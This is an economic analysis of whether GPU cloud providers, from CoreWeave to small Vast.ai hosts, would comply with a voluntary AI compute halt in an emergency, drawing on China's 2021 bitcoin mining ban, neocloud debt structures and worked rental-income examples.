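Argo Blockchain, a smaller listed miner, may better show how much the ban helped an operator that simply kept running. Harper and Vera's monthly figures show that it produced between 163 and 167 bitcoins in each month from April to June, 225 in July, 206 in August and 165 in September. This pattern is consistent with a fleet of roughly constant size, although Argo may have made some changes to its machines. On these figures, its output rose by about a third at most and returned to normal within three months of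 the shutdown.

### The fall in the bitcoin price

Miners pay for electricity in ordinary money, so the value of their bitcoins matters as much as the number. Bitcoin fell from about $55,000 in early May to below $30,000 in July. If one EH/s earned the remaining miners 5.5 bitcoins a day before the ban and 9.5 afterwards, its daily revenue fell from about $302,000 in early May to $285,000 when bitcoin was at $30,000. Without the increase in the miners' share, it would have fallen to $165,000.

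The price formula gives much the same answer. The network pays in bitcoin, so a 45% fall in the bitcoin price cuts miners' dollar revenue as much as losing 45% of demand would (*d* = 0.45). The difficulty also fell by 45%, as if owners had withdrawn that share of capacity, so the two effects cancel out.

AFP attributed the fall in bitcoin's price partly to Beijing's crackdown, which had also targeted trading. An AI emergency could likewise reduce both the supply of computing power and the demand for it, which would shrink the windfall for small providers.

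Dollar revenue per unit of computing more than doubled between June and August, but much of the increase came from a recovery in the bitcoin price. The dollar figure therefore overstates how much the ban raised the reward for staying online.

### How quickly capacity returned

The seven-day average hashrate had doubled from its low to 140 EH/s by the end of September. The network's hashrate passed its May record in December, according to Feng, so the recovery took a little under six months. By then miners were earning less bitcoin per unit of computing than at the start of the year.

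This is roughly what economic theory predicts. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that higher rewards attract new machines until mining is no more profitable than before. Unless a ban permanently lowers the bitcoin price, computing power should therefore recover elsewhere. A shortage of new equipment can slow the recovery, but existing machines are easy to move.

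Moving the machines took longer than many owners had hoped because sites with power and rack space were scarce. Shenzhen-based BIT Mining had more than 50,000 machines in China in April but moved fewer than 10,000 to Kazakhstan in two months, according to The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate has recovered by 50% since June crash* (2021). The American hosting company Compute North had no space left for the rest of the year. Much of the early recovery in hash rate came from new machines that North American miners had ordered before the ban.

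The S9, an outdated mining machine that uses more than twice as much electricity as a newer model for the same output, made up 25–30% of active machines for much of 2021. Harper and Vera attribute its revival to that year's high mining revenue.

Chinese owners who could not move their machines had to store or sell them. Prices for the newest models fell by 48% over the summer, partly because so many came up for sale at once. Some owners stored theirs at first, hoping the ban would not last, and sold them when they realized it would. During a voluntary halt, a GPU owner could likewise keep its promise to switch off but sell the hardware to someone who had promised nothing. An agreement would have to restrict sales to prevent this.

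By August 2021 the United States had 35.4% of the world's hashrate, more than double its April level, and Kazakhstan's share had grown from 8.2% to 18.1%, as Mathis (2021) reports in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*. Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity, raised taxes on miners and began pursuing unregistered ones. By January 2022 its share had fallen to 13.2%.

### Mining returned to China too

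Cambridge's estimate of China's share was zero in July and August 2021. In September it jumped to 22.3%, or 30.47 EH/s, and it was still 21.1% in January 2022. Also in September 2021, China's planning agency prohibited new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

These estimates come from mining pools, which combine the computing power of many miners and divide the rewards. A few pools tell Cambridge how much of their computing power comes from each country, based on their members' internet addresses. Cambridge then assumes that the rest of the world's miners have the same distribution. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the sample covers only 32–38% of the hashrate and consists largely of pools once headquartered in China. Miners can also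 hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay service. For instance, the estimates for Germany and Ireland are suspiciously high because Cambridge knows of no significant mining in either country.

Cambridge doubts that so much mining could have restarted in one month, since operators would have had to find or build hidden sites. It thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped. They probably used foreign relays during the summer, then switched to local ones as they grew less afraid of being caught. Miners also had a reason to prefer local relays, which are faster, because a miner with a slow connection can lose a reward to a rival.

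The figure of zero was therefore probably too low, but most Chinese miners must have stopped, because the world's hashrate fell by half. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) finds that China's measured share before the ban closely matches the fall in total hashrate.

The number that had resumed by January is less certain. An anonymous industry insider told the state-run Global Times in November that at least 80–90% of Chinese capacity had closed or moved abroad (*China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining*). If China had 46% of a 180 EH/s network before the ban, the remaining 10–20% would be 8–17 EH/s, at most about half of Cambridge's September estimate.

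After the ban, investigators in China's Jiangsu province traced more than 4,500 internet addresses that they linked to cryptocurrency mining, 21% of them inside government agencies, public schools and enterprises, according to The Block. Those addresses accounted for only about 0.01 EH/s of computing power, so the finding confirms that people were mining covertly but does not support any particular estimate of the national total.

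The ban did not end mining in the long run either. China had 14% of the world's hashrate in October 2025, according to Hashrate Index data in the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025). Miners were using cheap electricity and spare data center space in some provinces.

### How far the comparison extends to GPUs

The miners who profited in the summer of 2021 were mostly outside China and broke no rule by continuing. Their earnings show how large the reward for staying online can be, but not how many operators would break a promise to get it. The covert miners in China are better evidence of defiance. Even if Cambridge overestimated their share by a factor of two, they still did about a tenth of the world's bitcoin mining in January 2022. The authorities were enforcing the ban with inspections and power cuts, which a voluntary halt would not have.

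Covert miners had an advantage over GPU providers because they did not need customers. Bitcoin's software pays whoever finds a block, without a contract or proof of identity. A GPU provider has to advertise, sign up customers and collect payment, which would make it easier for the organizers of a halt to notice. Its customers may also refuse to deal with a company ignoring an emergency.

Bitcoin's software keeps issuing new coins, but AI customers can stop buying altogether. If demand fell more than supply, the remaining GPU providers would earn less than before the halt.

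If the owners alone stopped, GPU rents could rise by more than miners' pay did, because *e* + *h* for GPUs is probably below 1 at first. If the sum were 0.5, withdrawing half the capacity would quadruple the rent, rather than double it as it would at 1. The ban provides no evidence about the elasticity of demand for AI, because bitcoin's elasticity of 1 follows from its fixed reward.

GPU owners could also resume operating faster than Chinese miners. Many miners lost their electricity supply and had to find a site in another country before they could earn anything. A GPU provider that joined a voluntary halt would still have its machines installed and connected, and could switch them back on within hours if the rent rose enough to tempt it.

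## CoreWeave in late 2026: how debt and contracts shape the choice to stop

A GPU cloud's debts and contracts affect whether it could afford to join a halt and whether its owners would want to. CoreWeave is the best-documented example because its shares are publicly traded. It began as a cryptocurrency miner in 2017 and now rents GPUs to customers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It is far larger than most neoclouds, but many of them finance their GPUs in much the same way.

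### The October credit squeeze

In October 2026, investors began to doubt that CoreWeave would repay its debts. The latest quarterly reports from large cloud companies had contained signs of data center delays and slower spending growth. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15% in a week, and the yield on its 2030 bonds rose five percentage points to nearly 16%, according to CNA. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price if the company repaid in full.

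Most reports put CoreWeave's debt at about $50 billion, which includes leases. At the end of June, the company owed $35.1 billion in loans and bonds and $16.5 billion in lease payments, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026).

Investors can insure a company's bonds against default, and the price of that insurance implies a probability of default. In mid-October, quotes for insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt ranged from $10.38 to $11.95 a year. The usual assumption is that bondholders recover 40% of their money after a default, so the insurer would lose $60. The implied probability of default within five years is roughly 1 − exp(−5 × annual price ÷ 60), which gives 58% at the lower price and 63% at the higher one.

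This method overstates the risk, because insurers charge for bearing risk on top of expected losses. Users of the betting site Polymarket put the chance of CoreWeave going bankrupt by 2029 at only 28%, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). But bankruptcy is a narrower event than default, and the bet covered a shorter period.

A week after CoreWeave's bonds slumped, its rival Nebius borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi for 364 days. The money is for data centers and GPUs that will take years to pay for themselves, so Nebius will probably need to refinance the loan, as ABC Money's *Nebius secures $3.5bn Citi financing facility for AI build-out* (2026) points out. If a halt were under way when the loan fell due, lenders might not want to refinance a company whose machines were off. However, Nebius has more than $40 billion of contracts with customers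 such as Microsoft and Meta to borrow against.

Gartner predicted in October that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030. It calculates that owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and earn a 12% return, but expects at most $3.6 trillion, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). A neocloud that loses its independence may still keep its GPUs running under a new owner, so this forecast is compatible with Gartner's other prediction that neoclouds will hold a fifth of the AI cloud market by 2030.

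Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week* cites a report by The Information that industry executives expected only seven to ten of several hundred neoclouds to survive. Elon Musk said debt financing had become almost unavailable to companies that earned little outside AI data centers, and warned that more than 200 neoclouds could be in severe difficulty. Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns* notes that his company SpaceX competes with them.

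### The position in December

CoreWeave kept growing quickly in the third quarter, but its debts grew too. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, and an operating profit of $207 million. Its interest costs were $846 million, four times that profit, and it lost $709 million overall. Its loans and bonds grew by a third in three months, to $46.8 billion.

About $10.6 billion of this debt falls due within a year, and CoreWeave had just over $4 billion in cash, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie*, an Investing.com analysis. It expected customers to pay about $9 billion in advance over the next three months. It also had $5.7 billion in unused credit lines and had met all its lenders' financial conditions through September, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

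The results reassured investors only briefly. By late November the shares had fallen below their 2025 IPO price of $40, and the company's 2031 bonds yielded almost 18%. The bonds still yielded 16.2% on 1 December, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, a German analysis. CoreWeave's finance chief ruled out issuing more unsecured parent-company debt at such yields through 2027, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

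Yet in the first days of December, lenders offered more than $10 billion for a $4.3 billion loan to CoreWeave. The offered interest rate was only 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark because the loan is backed by GPUs and a contract with Meta, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*.

The other setbacks reported that autumn were mostly failed or disappointing share sales rather than bankruptcies. The Australian neocloud Firmus canceled its stock market listing, shares in South Korea's Elice fell more than 30% after their debut, and investors in Britain's Nscale resisted its proposed $30 billion valuation, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*.

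### How a GPU-backed loan works

The Meta-backed loan follows a pattern that CoreWeave has used several times:

1. CoreWeave sets up a separate company to borrow the money and hold the GPUs.
2. A customer with a strong credit rating commits to renting the GPUs for several years, most often five, under a take-or-pay contract.
3. Lenders compare the cash the project should generate, after operating costs, with its interest and repayments. They usually want at least 1.3 times as much cash as the project owes in each period, which lets it borrow 70–80% of the equipment's value.
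4. The borrower draws the money as it buys GPUs, and pledges both the GPUs and the contract income to the lenders.
5. The customer's payments cover operating costs, interest and repayments, and CoreWeave keeps what is left.

The contract makes borrowing much cheaper. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) calculate in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that CoreWeave paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta, compared with about 10% on its unsecured bonds. Meta itself pays about 5% to borrow. The lenders rely on Meta's ability to pay, and they charge a little extra in case CoreWeave fails to deliver.

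A $2.6 billion loan from August gives lenders less certainty about future income. It lasts about five years, longer than the average customer contract behind it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). CoreWeave will therefore have to find new customers before it has repaid the loan. The lenders obtained a guarantee from the parent company and a claim on nearly all the borrower's assets. The borrower must also keep its cash at no less than 1.35 times its debt payments, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

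CoreWeave's third-quarter results suggest how soon such a project would get into trouble if its revenue stopped. By the company's adjusted figures, operating costs excluding depreciation took about $38 of every $100 in revenue, leaving $62. Suppose a project has $100 in annual revenue and the same costs. If the remaining $62 is exactly 1.35 times its debt payments, it owes its lenders $46 a year and has $16 to spare. One month without revenue would breach the 1.35 condition. Within two or three months, depending on how much it could save on operating costs, its cash for the year would no longer cover its debt payments.

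The lenders could then waive the breach, demand early repayment or take the GPUs and find another operator. Borrowing through separate companies gives CoreWeave only limited protection, because the lenders behind $41.6 billion of its $46.8 billion of debt have a claim on CoreWeave itself as well as on the pledged assets. If one large project stopped paying, CoreWeave would probably have to cover the loss.

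### Nvidia's guarantees

Nvidia has started guaranteeing the income of some neoclouds that buy its chips. Under a $6.3 billion agreement that CoreWeave announced in 2025, Nvidia will buy any unsold CoreWeave capacity until April 2032. The guarantee couldn't replace CoreWeave's income for long, since $6.3 billion is less than two quarters of its current revenue.

Nvidia has since made similar offers to other neoclouds, typically for six years. Nishball and colleagues give an example in which Nvidia promises to pay at least $3.68 an hour for a GB300 in the first year. If the neocloud finds a customer at $6.75, it keeps the first $3.68 and gives Nvidia 40% of the rest, leaving it with $5.52. If it finds no customers and has to sell to Nvidia, its investors earn little or nothing, but it can still repay its lenders.

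In a demand-side halt, a guarantee from Nvidia to buy unsold capacity could keep a neocloud from seeking replacement customers it would normally reject. Once developers' contracts ended, Nvidia would have to buy the capacity and could leave the GPUs off. In a supply-side halt, the guarantee would probably not apply, because a neocloud that refuses to rent out its GPUs still has willing customers. Organizers would have to persuade Nvidia to treat deliberately idle machines as unsold.

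Sharing revenue with Nvidia also reduces what a neocloud would gain by defying a halt. If the rent rose 2.5-fold, from $6.75 to $16.88 an hour, the neocloud would earn an extra $6.08 an hour instead of $10.13. Nvidia would receive the other $4.05, so it would profit when its customers defied the halt.

### Why a price jump would bring CoreWeave little

CoreWeave has already sold most of its capacity at agreed prices. Contracts brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for its share listing, and their average length reached five years in 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. At the end of September 2026, it expected $132.5 billion in future revenue from signed contracts. Meta has committed $35 billion through 2032 and OpenAI about $22 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*

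If CoreWeave could sell 10% of its capacity at market prices, and a halt raised those prices 2.5-fold, its revenue would rise by only 15%. That is about $550 million a quarter, less than its third-quarter loss. Revenue would rise by 150% for an operator that sold all its capacity by the hour.

CoreWeave gains something from scarcity. It raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said it was holding back some capacity it could have sold immediately. A halt would make that capacity more valuable. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, thought limits on building data centers would raise the value of the capacity CoreWeave already rents out (Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026)).

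CoreWeave's contracts last five years on average, so it could renew few of them at higher prices during a halt of a month or two.

### What stopping would cost

If customers kept paying during a halt, switching off would be cheap for CoreWeave, or even profitable. It could save up to about $370 million a quarter on electricity, assuming that its roughly 1.7 gigawatts of power in use would otherwise run at full load and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

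The next table shows what the operator has left after switching off for a full year. It uses the same example, with $38 of operating costs and $46 of debt payments for every $100 of normal revenue.

| Payments that continue | All operating costs saved | No operating costs saved |
|---|---|---|
| All | +$54 | +$16 |
| Two-thirds | +$21 | −$17 |
| None | −$46 | −$84 |

A real operator's savings would fall between the two columns. The middle row roughly represents a halt in which only the financially strongest customers pay. Deutsche Bank estimates that these customers account for about two-thirds of CoreWeave's contracted revenue, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. The other customers include AI developers that may have little income during a halt.

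If nobody paid CoreWeave, its $4 billion in cash would cover its bills for about two and a half months. Each quarter, it has $1.4 billion in operating costs, more than $1 billion in interest, and an average of $2.65 billion in debt falling due. If it could eliminate all its operating costs, the cash would last a little over three months. These estimates assume that it stops buying new equipment and that no lender lets it draw on its unused credit lines.

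A large cloud would be much better able than CoreWeave to wait out a halt. Lenders have charged large clouds 0.18 percentage points more than a safe benchmark this autumn, compared with 5.57 points for CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, according to *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026). These are three-month medians, so they understate how expensive CoreWeave's debt had become by late November.

### Whether customers would have to pay

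CoreWeave's take-or-pay contracts would give it a strong claim to payment if customers stopped using its GPUs in a halt, as long as it kept the GPUs available. If CoreWeave switched the GPUs off itself, it would probably be breaking the contracts, and customers would not normally have to pay. In its results, CoreWeave describes the $132.5 billion of future revenue as "subject to the satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements".

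Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event beyond its control, such as a war or a government order. A voluntary halt fits such a clause badly because the operator could keep its machines running. New York courts, whose law governs many American commercial contracts, interpret these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), the state's highest court refused to excuse the operators of a roller-skating rink who could not obtain the liability insurance that their lease required.

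A neocloud that halted voluntarily could be liable for breach of contract. A government order to stop would give it a much better defense, so a neocloud that wanted to halt might prefer to be ordered to.

Some cloud contracts also let the provider suspend a customer for safety reasons. Amazon's standard customer agreement has long allowed Amazon to suspend use that poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else, and the customer still owes any fees incurred during the suspension. A neocloud with a similar clause might be able to cut off a customer running a dangerous model, but it would be harder to justify cutting off every customer because of one customer's model.

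The simplest solution would be for customers to agree to the stop. Fortune (2025) reported that when a data center's opening was delayed in 2025, the affected customer accepted a later schedule and extended the contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. But the customer's money arrived later, and a lender would not necessarily wait for it. Customers do not always accept delays either, and Microsoft pulled out of a British data center deal with Nscale after delays in getting power.

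Lenders may have to agree too, because loans of this kind usually prevent the borrower from changing its main customer contract without the lender's permission. Getting consent from customers and lenders would take weeks, so organizers would do better to arrange it before an emergency.

Customers that have paid in advance are in a weaker position. Some neoclouds demand the full price of a one-year contract up front, according to Nishball and colleagues. A neocloud that has collected the money can afford to switch off for a while, but its customers might sue for refunds. Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom* lists disputes over take-or-pay contracts among the industry's likely sources of litigation.

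### Why owners close to insolvency may gamble

The shareholders of a heavily indebted company may prefer a risky course even when it lowers the company's expected value. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this conflict between shareholders and lenders in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. If the company is worth less than its debts, further losses fall on the lenders, while shareholders still benefit from a gain large enough to raise the company's value above those debts.

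Suppose a neocloud owes 100. If it joins the halt, its assets will be worth 70, and the lenders will get all of it. If it keeps running, there is a 30% chance that high rents will raise its assets to 150 and a 70% chance that lawsuits and lost customers will reduce them to 30.

| Outcome | Total value | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Run and succeed (30%) | 150 | 100 | 50 |
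| Run and fail (70%) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Run, on average | 66 | 51 | 15 |

Running reduces the expected total from 70 to 66 but raises the owners' expected share from nothing to 15. The owners would prefer to stop only if stopping left assets worth more than 115. The incentive to keep running can therefore affect a company that is still solvent but has little value left for its shareholders.

It also makes compensation expensive. If organizers paid this neocloud 30 to stop, its lenders would recover their money in full, but its owners would still get nothing. The payment would have to exceed 45 to persuade the owners.

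The lenders could make a cheaper offer by letting the owners keep 17 of the 70 in return for stopping. The owners would then get more than the 15 they expect from running, and the lenders would get 53 instead of 51. Both sides can gain because the assets are worth more if the company stops. A single bank could make such an offer quickly, but hundreds of bondholders would struggle to agree on one during an emergency.

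The argument does not fit CoreWeave especially well. Its accounts show $87.4 billion of liabilities and only $4 billion of shareholders' equity, but its shares were worth roughly $20 billion even at their low in late November, so shareholders still had a lot to lose. It has also committed most of its capacity at fixed prices, so it would have to break its contracts to make much from the shortage. The argument is stronger for an indebted neocloud with short contracts, which could raise its prices soon after a halt began.

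### What distressed companies have done

Studies have found mixed evidence on whether failing companies gamble. Allan Eisdorfer's *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (2008), which uses 40 years of data, finds that distressed companies invest more when markets are more volatile, while healthy companies tend to do the opposite. The distressed companies' investments also created less value in uncertain times, as one would expect if their owners were gambling with lenders' money.

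Studies of financial companies provide similar evidence. Benjamin Esty (1997) found that American savings banks owned by shareholders took more risk in the 1980s than those owned by their depositors. Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar (2011) studied New Century, a large American mortgage lender. When rising interest rates hurt the company in 2004, it responded by issuing many more loans on which borrowers initially paid only interest.

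Other studies suggest that financially weak companies don't take more risk. Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan (1998) examined 31 companies that got into financial trouble after borrowing heavily, and found no evidence that they made riskier bets. Joshua Rauh (2009) found that companies with weak credit ratings and underfunded pension plans invested more of their pension money in safe assets. Erik Gilje (2016) found that oil and gas companies reduced the risk of their investments as they approached financial distress.

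The companies Gilje studied resemble neoclouds more closely than the savings banks do, since they also borrow to buy expensive physical assets. The savings banks' depositors had government insurance and little reason to monitor managers. Lenders who finance GPUs can lose their money, and they set financial conditions that let them intervene early. That should make a reckless gamble less likely at a neocloud with large secured loans, but none of these studies looked at companies asked to stop operating in an emergency.

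### Pressure on a large neocloud to comply

A large neocloud has several reasons to comply with a halt that are unrelated to its shareholders' appetite for risk. CoreWeave operates 51 data centers and publishes its accounts, so it could not defy a halt unnoticed. It also depends on a few big customers, with Microsoft and Meta among the largest, that the halt's organizers would approach anyway. Those two companies could ask CoreWeave to switch off the machines they rent while they kept paying.

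CoreWeave also needs Nvidia, which is its main chip supplier, one of its investors and the guarantor of its unsold capacity. It plans to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and data centers this year, so a threat to delay its next chips would be serious. But Nvidia would have to be willing to make that threat when it could be earning more from neoclouds that kept running.

Lenders are a less reliable source of pressure. They would oppose defiance if it put a valuable contract at risk or exposed the company to large lawsuits. CoreWeave's lenders have included Blackstone, Carlyle and BlackRock, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, and such firms have reputations to protect. But if customers stopped paying for idle machines, running them would be the lenders' best hope of repayment, and they might push a neocloud to defy the halt even if its managers wanted to join.

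AI developers could have a similar influence over some smaller neoclouds. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to IT-Online (2026). If Anthropic joined a halt and kept paying, both companies could afford to leave the machines it rents switched off. This approach would be harder with neoclouds that sell to many small customers, because the halt's organizers would need agreements with far more companies, most of them less able to pay for idle machines.

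## A marketplace host with eight GPUs: what stopping costs and what running pays

Unlike CoreWeave, the smallest GPU owners sell much of their capacity at current prices, so a halt that made GPUs scarce could raise their income within days if they kept renting them out. A small owner who stopped may have too little cash to last through even a short halt.

### Who the smallest operators are

Some recent entrants have no background in computing. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) mentions the shoemaker Allbirds, a whiskey importer, a recruitment website and a TV production company. Newcomers like these look for sites that bigger companies ignore, such as a two-megawatt waste-to-energy plant, which would power well over 1,000 H100s.

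Marketplace hosts can be far smaller. On Vast.ai, they range from people with one gaming card at home to whole data centers. Vast.ai's host guide, *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (2026), estimates that four RTX 5090 gaming cards bring in $700 to $1,400 a month if customers rent them 80% of the time. Hosts with eight-GPU H100 servers are near the top of that range in size. Spheron (2026), a competitor, describes the owners of such servers on Vast.ai as data centers or well-funded operators.

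Small owners pay more to borrow than large ones. Burch and Margulies put the interest rate at 9% for established neoclouds and 11% or more for newcomers. Lenders want a signed customer contract, but many customers won't sign until they have seen the chips installed. A host that sells by the hour has no long contract to show. Vast.ai offers its hosts financing and introduces them to businesses that reserve capacity in advance. Other hosts presumably use savings or an ordinary business loan, which the owner often has to guarantee personally.

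### What the marketplace keeps

Vast.ai's customers pay about 25% more than its hosts receive, so the platform keeps about 20% of the rent. It used to deduct a fee from hosts' earnings but replaced this with a surcharge on the customer's price, according to its *June 2024 Product Update* (2024). Its page for larger suppliers, *For Neoclouds*, gives the host's share as 75%.

Other marketplaces charge similar fees. QuickPod's *Platform Fee* sets the rate at 20%, or 10% for its earliest hosts. Akash's *How Earnings Work* lists a 30% fee for its network of home machines, which pays owners in Akash's own cryptocurrency. TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) sets the fee at "twenty percent (25%)", so the true figure is unclear.

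Hosts earn money only while customers rent their machines. Vast.ai credits them by the second, according to its *GPU Hosting Earnings Calculator*. Utilization, the share of hours that customers rent, matters as much as the price. Marketplaces don't always publish it, and in its *Community Cloud host program*, Runpod tells hosts to ask for it. Basu (2026) found in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* that utilization of cheap cards on Vast.ai rose from about 57% before a surge in demand in spring 2026 to 94% after it.

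### How quickly hosts can raise prices

A Vast.ai host sets an hourly price and an end date for each on-demand offer, and neither can change once a customer has rented the machine. The host also chooses the longest rental it will accept, which can be as short as an hour. A host with a seven-day limit could rent out its whole server again at the new price within a week of a halt. A host that had offered a distant end date would have to honor the old price until that date, and a customer who expected a shortage would want to keep the machine.

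Prices can rise even faster on interruptible rentals, Vast.ai's version of spot capacity. Customers bid against each other and the highest bidder gets the machine, so the host doesn't need to do anything to raise the price. Runpod's hosts have less control, because they can set a minimum price for spot rentals but can't set the on-demand price.

The same contracts make it awkward to stop immediately. A Vast.ai host can withdraw its offer at any time but has to keep serving existing customers until their rentals end. TensorDock requires a month's written notice from a host with active customers, and it charges the host five times the hourly price for every hour of a long unplanned outage. For eight fully rented H100s at $2.35 an hour each, the charge would be $2,256 a day. A host that wanted to join a halt would do better to refuse new rentals and let the existing ones run out.

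Marketplace prices can respond quickly to a new source of demand. In May 2026, after a program for mining the cryptocurrency Pearl with GPUs became publicly available, the median price of an RTX 3090 on Vast.ai rose from 14.5 to 27.6 cents an hour in two weeks. Utilization of the card passed 95% within days.

Basu reports that prices for the cheap cards rose by an average of 38%, but is inconsistent about whether the rise took two weeks or began with Pearl's launch in March. Prices for data center GPUs, which few people used for mining, rose by 15%, so Basu attributes the other 23 percentage points of the cheap cards' rise to Pearl. Many cards had been idle before the rise, which let hosts sell about 65% more hours and might have kept prices from rising further.

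Basu also cites a video in which an owner describes moving five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl mining. The owner claimed to earn $220 a day, or $1.83 per GPU-hour, while Vast.ai's hosts typically earn 30 to 60 cents an hour from each of those cards. The video promoted mining, so the figure may overstate what mining pays.

### One month's account

Suppose a host buys eight H100s for $250,000 and borrows $200,000 of it at 14% over 36 months. Each month the host pays $6,836 on the loan, $1,000 for rack space and $1,000 for electricity. Customers rent 85% of the available hours at $2.35 per GPU-hour, the one-year contract price from March 2026, and the platform keeps 20% of what they pay.

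An average month has 730 hours, so the host's income and profit are:

- 8 GPUs × 730 hours × 85% = 4,964 GPU-hours sold
- 4,964 × $2.35 × 80% = $9,332 after the platform's fee
- $9,332 − $6,836 − $1,000 − $1,000 = $496 profit

These figures are not all equally well supported. Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026) prices what it calls an H100 server at $25,000 to $30,000 or more, but that amount fits a single GPU with its share of the networking. If so, eight would cost at least $200,000 to $240,000. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) cites a quote of $600,000 for a newer server with eight B200s.

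The 14% interest rate is a guess that assumes a lone host is riskier to lend to than a new neocloud. A lower rate would make little difference, since the loan would still cost about $6,550 a month at 11%. An eight-GPU H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so $1,000 a month would pay for its electricity at about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rack rent is also an assumption.

Actual rents vary widely. Spheron reports $1.80 to $2.50 for this type of H100 on Vast.ai, while Basu found a median asking price of $4.18 at the end of May, based on only ten listings.

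The next table compares this host with one that bought the same machines outright. The higher price, $5.88, is 2.5 times the normal price. The price would rise that much if owners withdrew 60% of capacity and *e* + *h* equaled 1.

| Monthly result | With the loan | Without debt |
|---|---|---|
| Running at $2.35 | +$496 | +$7,332 |
| Stopped | −$7,836 | −$1,000 |
| Running at $5.88 | +$14,495 | +$21,331 |
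| Running instead of stopping, at $5.88 | $22,331 better | $22,331 better |

The price jump tempts both hosts to keep running, and both gain the same amount by doing so because the loan payment falls due either way. But debt affects whether a host can afford to comply. An idle month costs the indebted host almost 16 months of normal profit, while the debt-free host loses what it normally makes in about four days.

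The windfall would still look larger to the indebted host. One month at the higher price would earn it as much as 29 normal months, compared with about three for the host without debt. Like the owners of a nearly insolvent neocloud, the indebted host might see a high-priced month as its best chance of getting out of debt. But if the owner has personally guaranteed the loan and the gamble fails, the owner could lose personal assets as well as the business.

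About $14,000 of the $22,331 comes from the price jump. The host would give up the other $8,332 by stopping even if prices didn't move. If prices rose by only 58%, the host would still be about $13,700 better off running than stopping. A halt might also help the host fill its empty hours. Selling all of those hours at $5.88 would raise the advantage to about $26,400.

Even at $2.00 an hour, roughly what Burch and Margulies reported for H100s in June, this host would lose about $900 a month by running and $7,836 by stopping. Rental income would cover the electricity until the price fell to about 25 cents an hour.

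If a halt covered only AI work, a host could switch to mining instead of going idle. Basu estimates that an H100 could mine $1.63 worth of Pearl an hour in June. Eight H100s mining all month would earn about $9,500, enough to pay all the indebted host's bills.

That is probably much too optimistic. Basu's own eight-hour trial on RTX 3090s earned tokens worth about 95 cents at June's price but cost $5.70 in rent. The token's price also fell from $1.70 to $0.61 within days in late May. The reward per GPU would shrink if thousands of idle H100s joined.

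### Reasons to stop anyway

Some owners would stop because they believed the danger was real. Yet eight GPUs are such a small share of the world's capacity that switching them off would barely reduce the danger, while the owner would bear the whole cost. This free-rider problem is less severe if the dangerous model can run on a single server, because then one host could make a difference. But a host usually can't see what its customers are running, so it would have to turn them all away to be sure it wasn't running the model.

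Concern for reputation could discourage compliance. Vast.ai gives each machine a reliability score based partly on its uptime, and Akash divides earnings according to how many GPUs each owner has and how long they stay online. A host that unplugged its server could therefore earn less after the halt than one that defied it, unless the platforms froze their scores. A host on Vast.ai could protect its score by leaving the server connected but withdrawing the offer, though the organizers would then have to trust that the machine was idle.

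A small host would worry less than CoreWeave would about the threat of losing access to new chips. According to Burch and Margulies, resellers deliver new B300 servers in eight to 16 weeks for a deposit of 10–20%. Nvidia would need its resellers to check every buyer against a list to punish a defiant host, and even then the host could order through another company. The threat would matter more to a newcomer that planned to expand quickly.

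Hosts might also fear punishment after the emergency. The US Constitution forbids criminal penalties for acts that were legal when committed, so hosts could not be prosecuted later for defying a voluntary halt. But officials could refuse to do business with them, and victims could sue hosts whose customers used the GPUs to cause harm.

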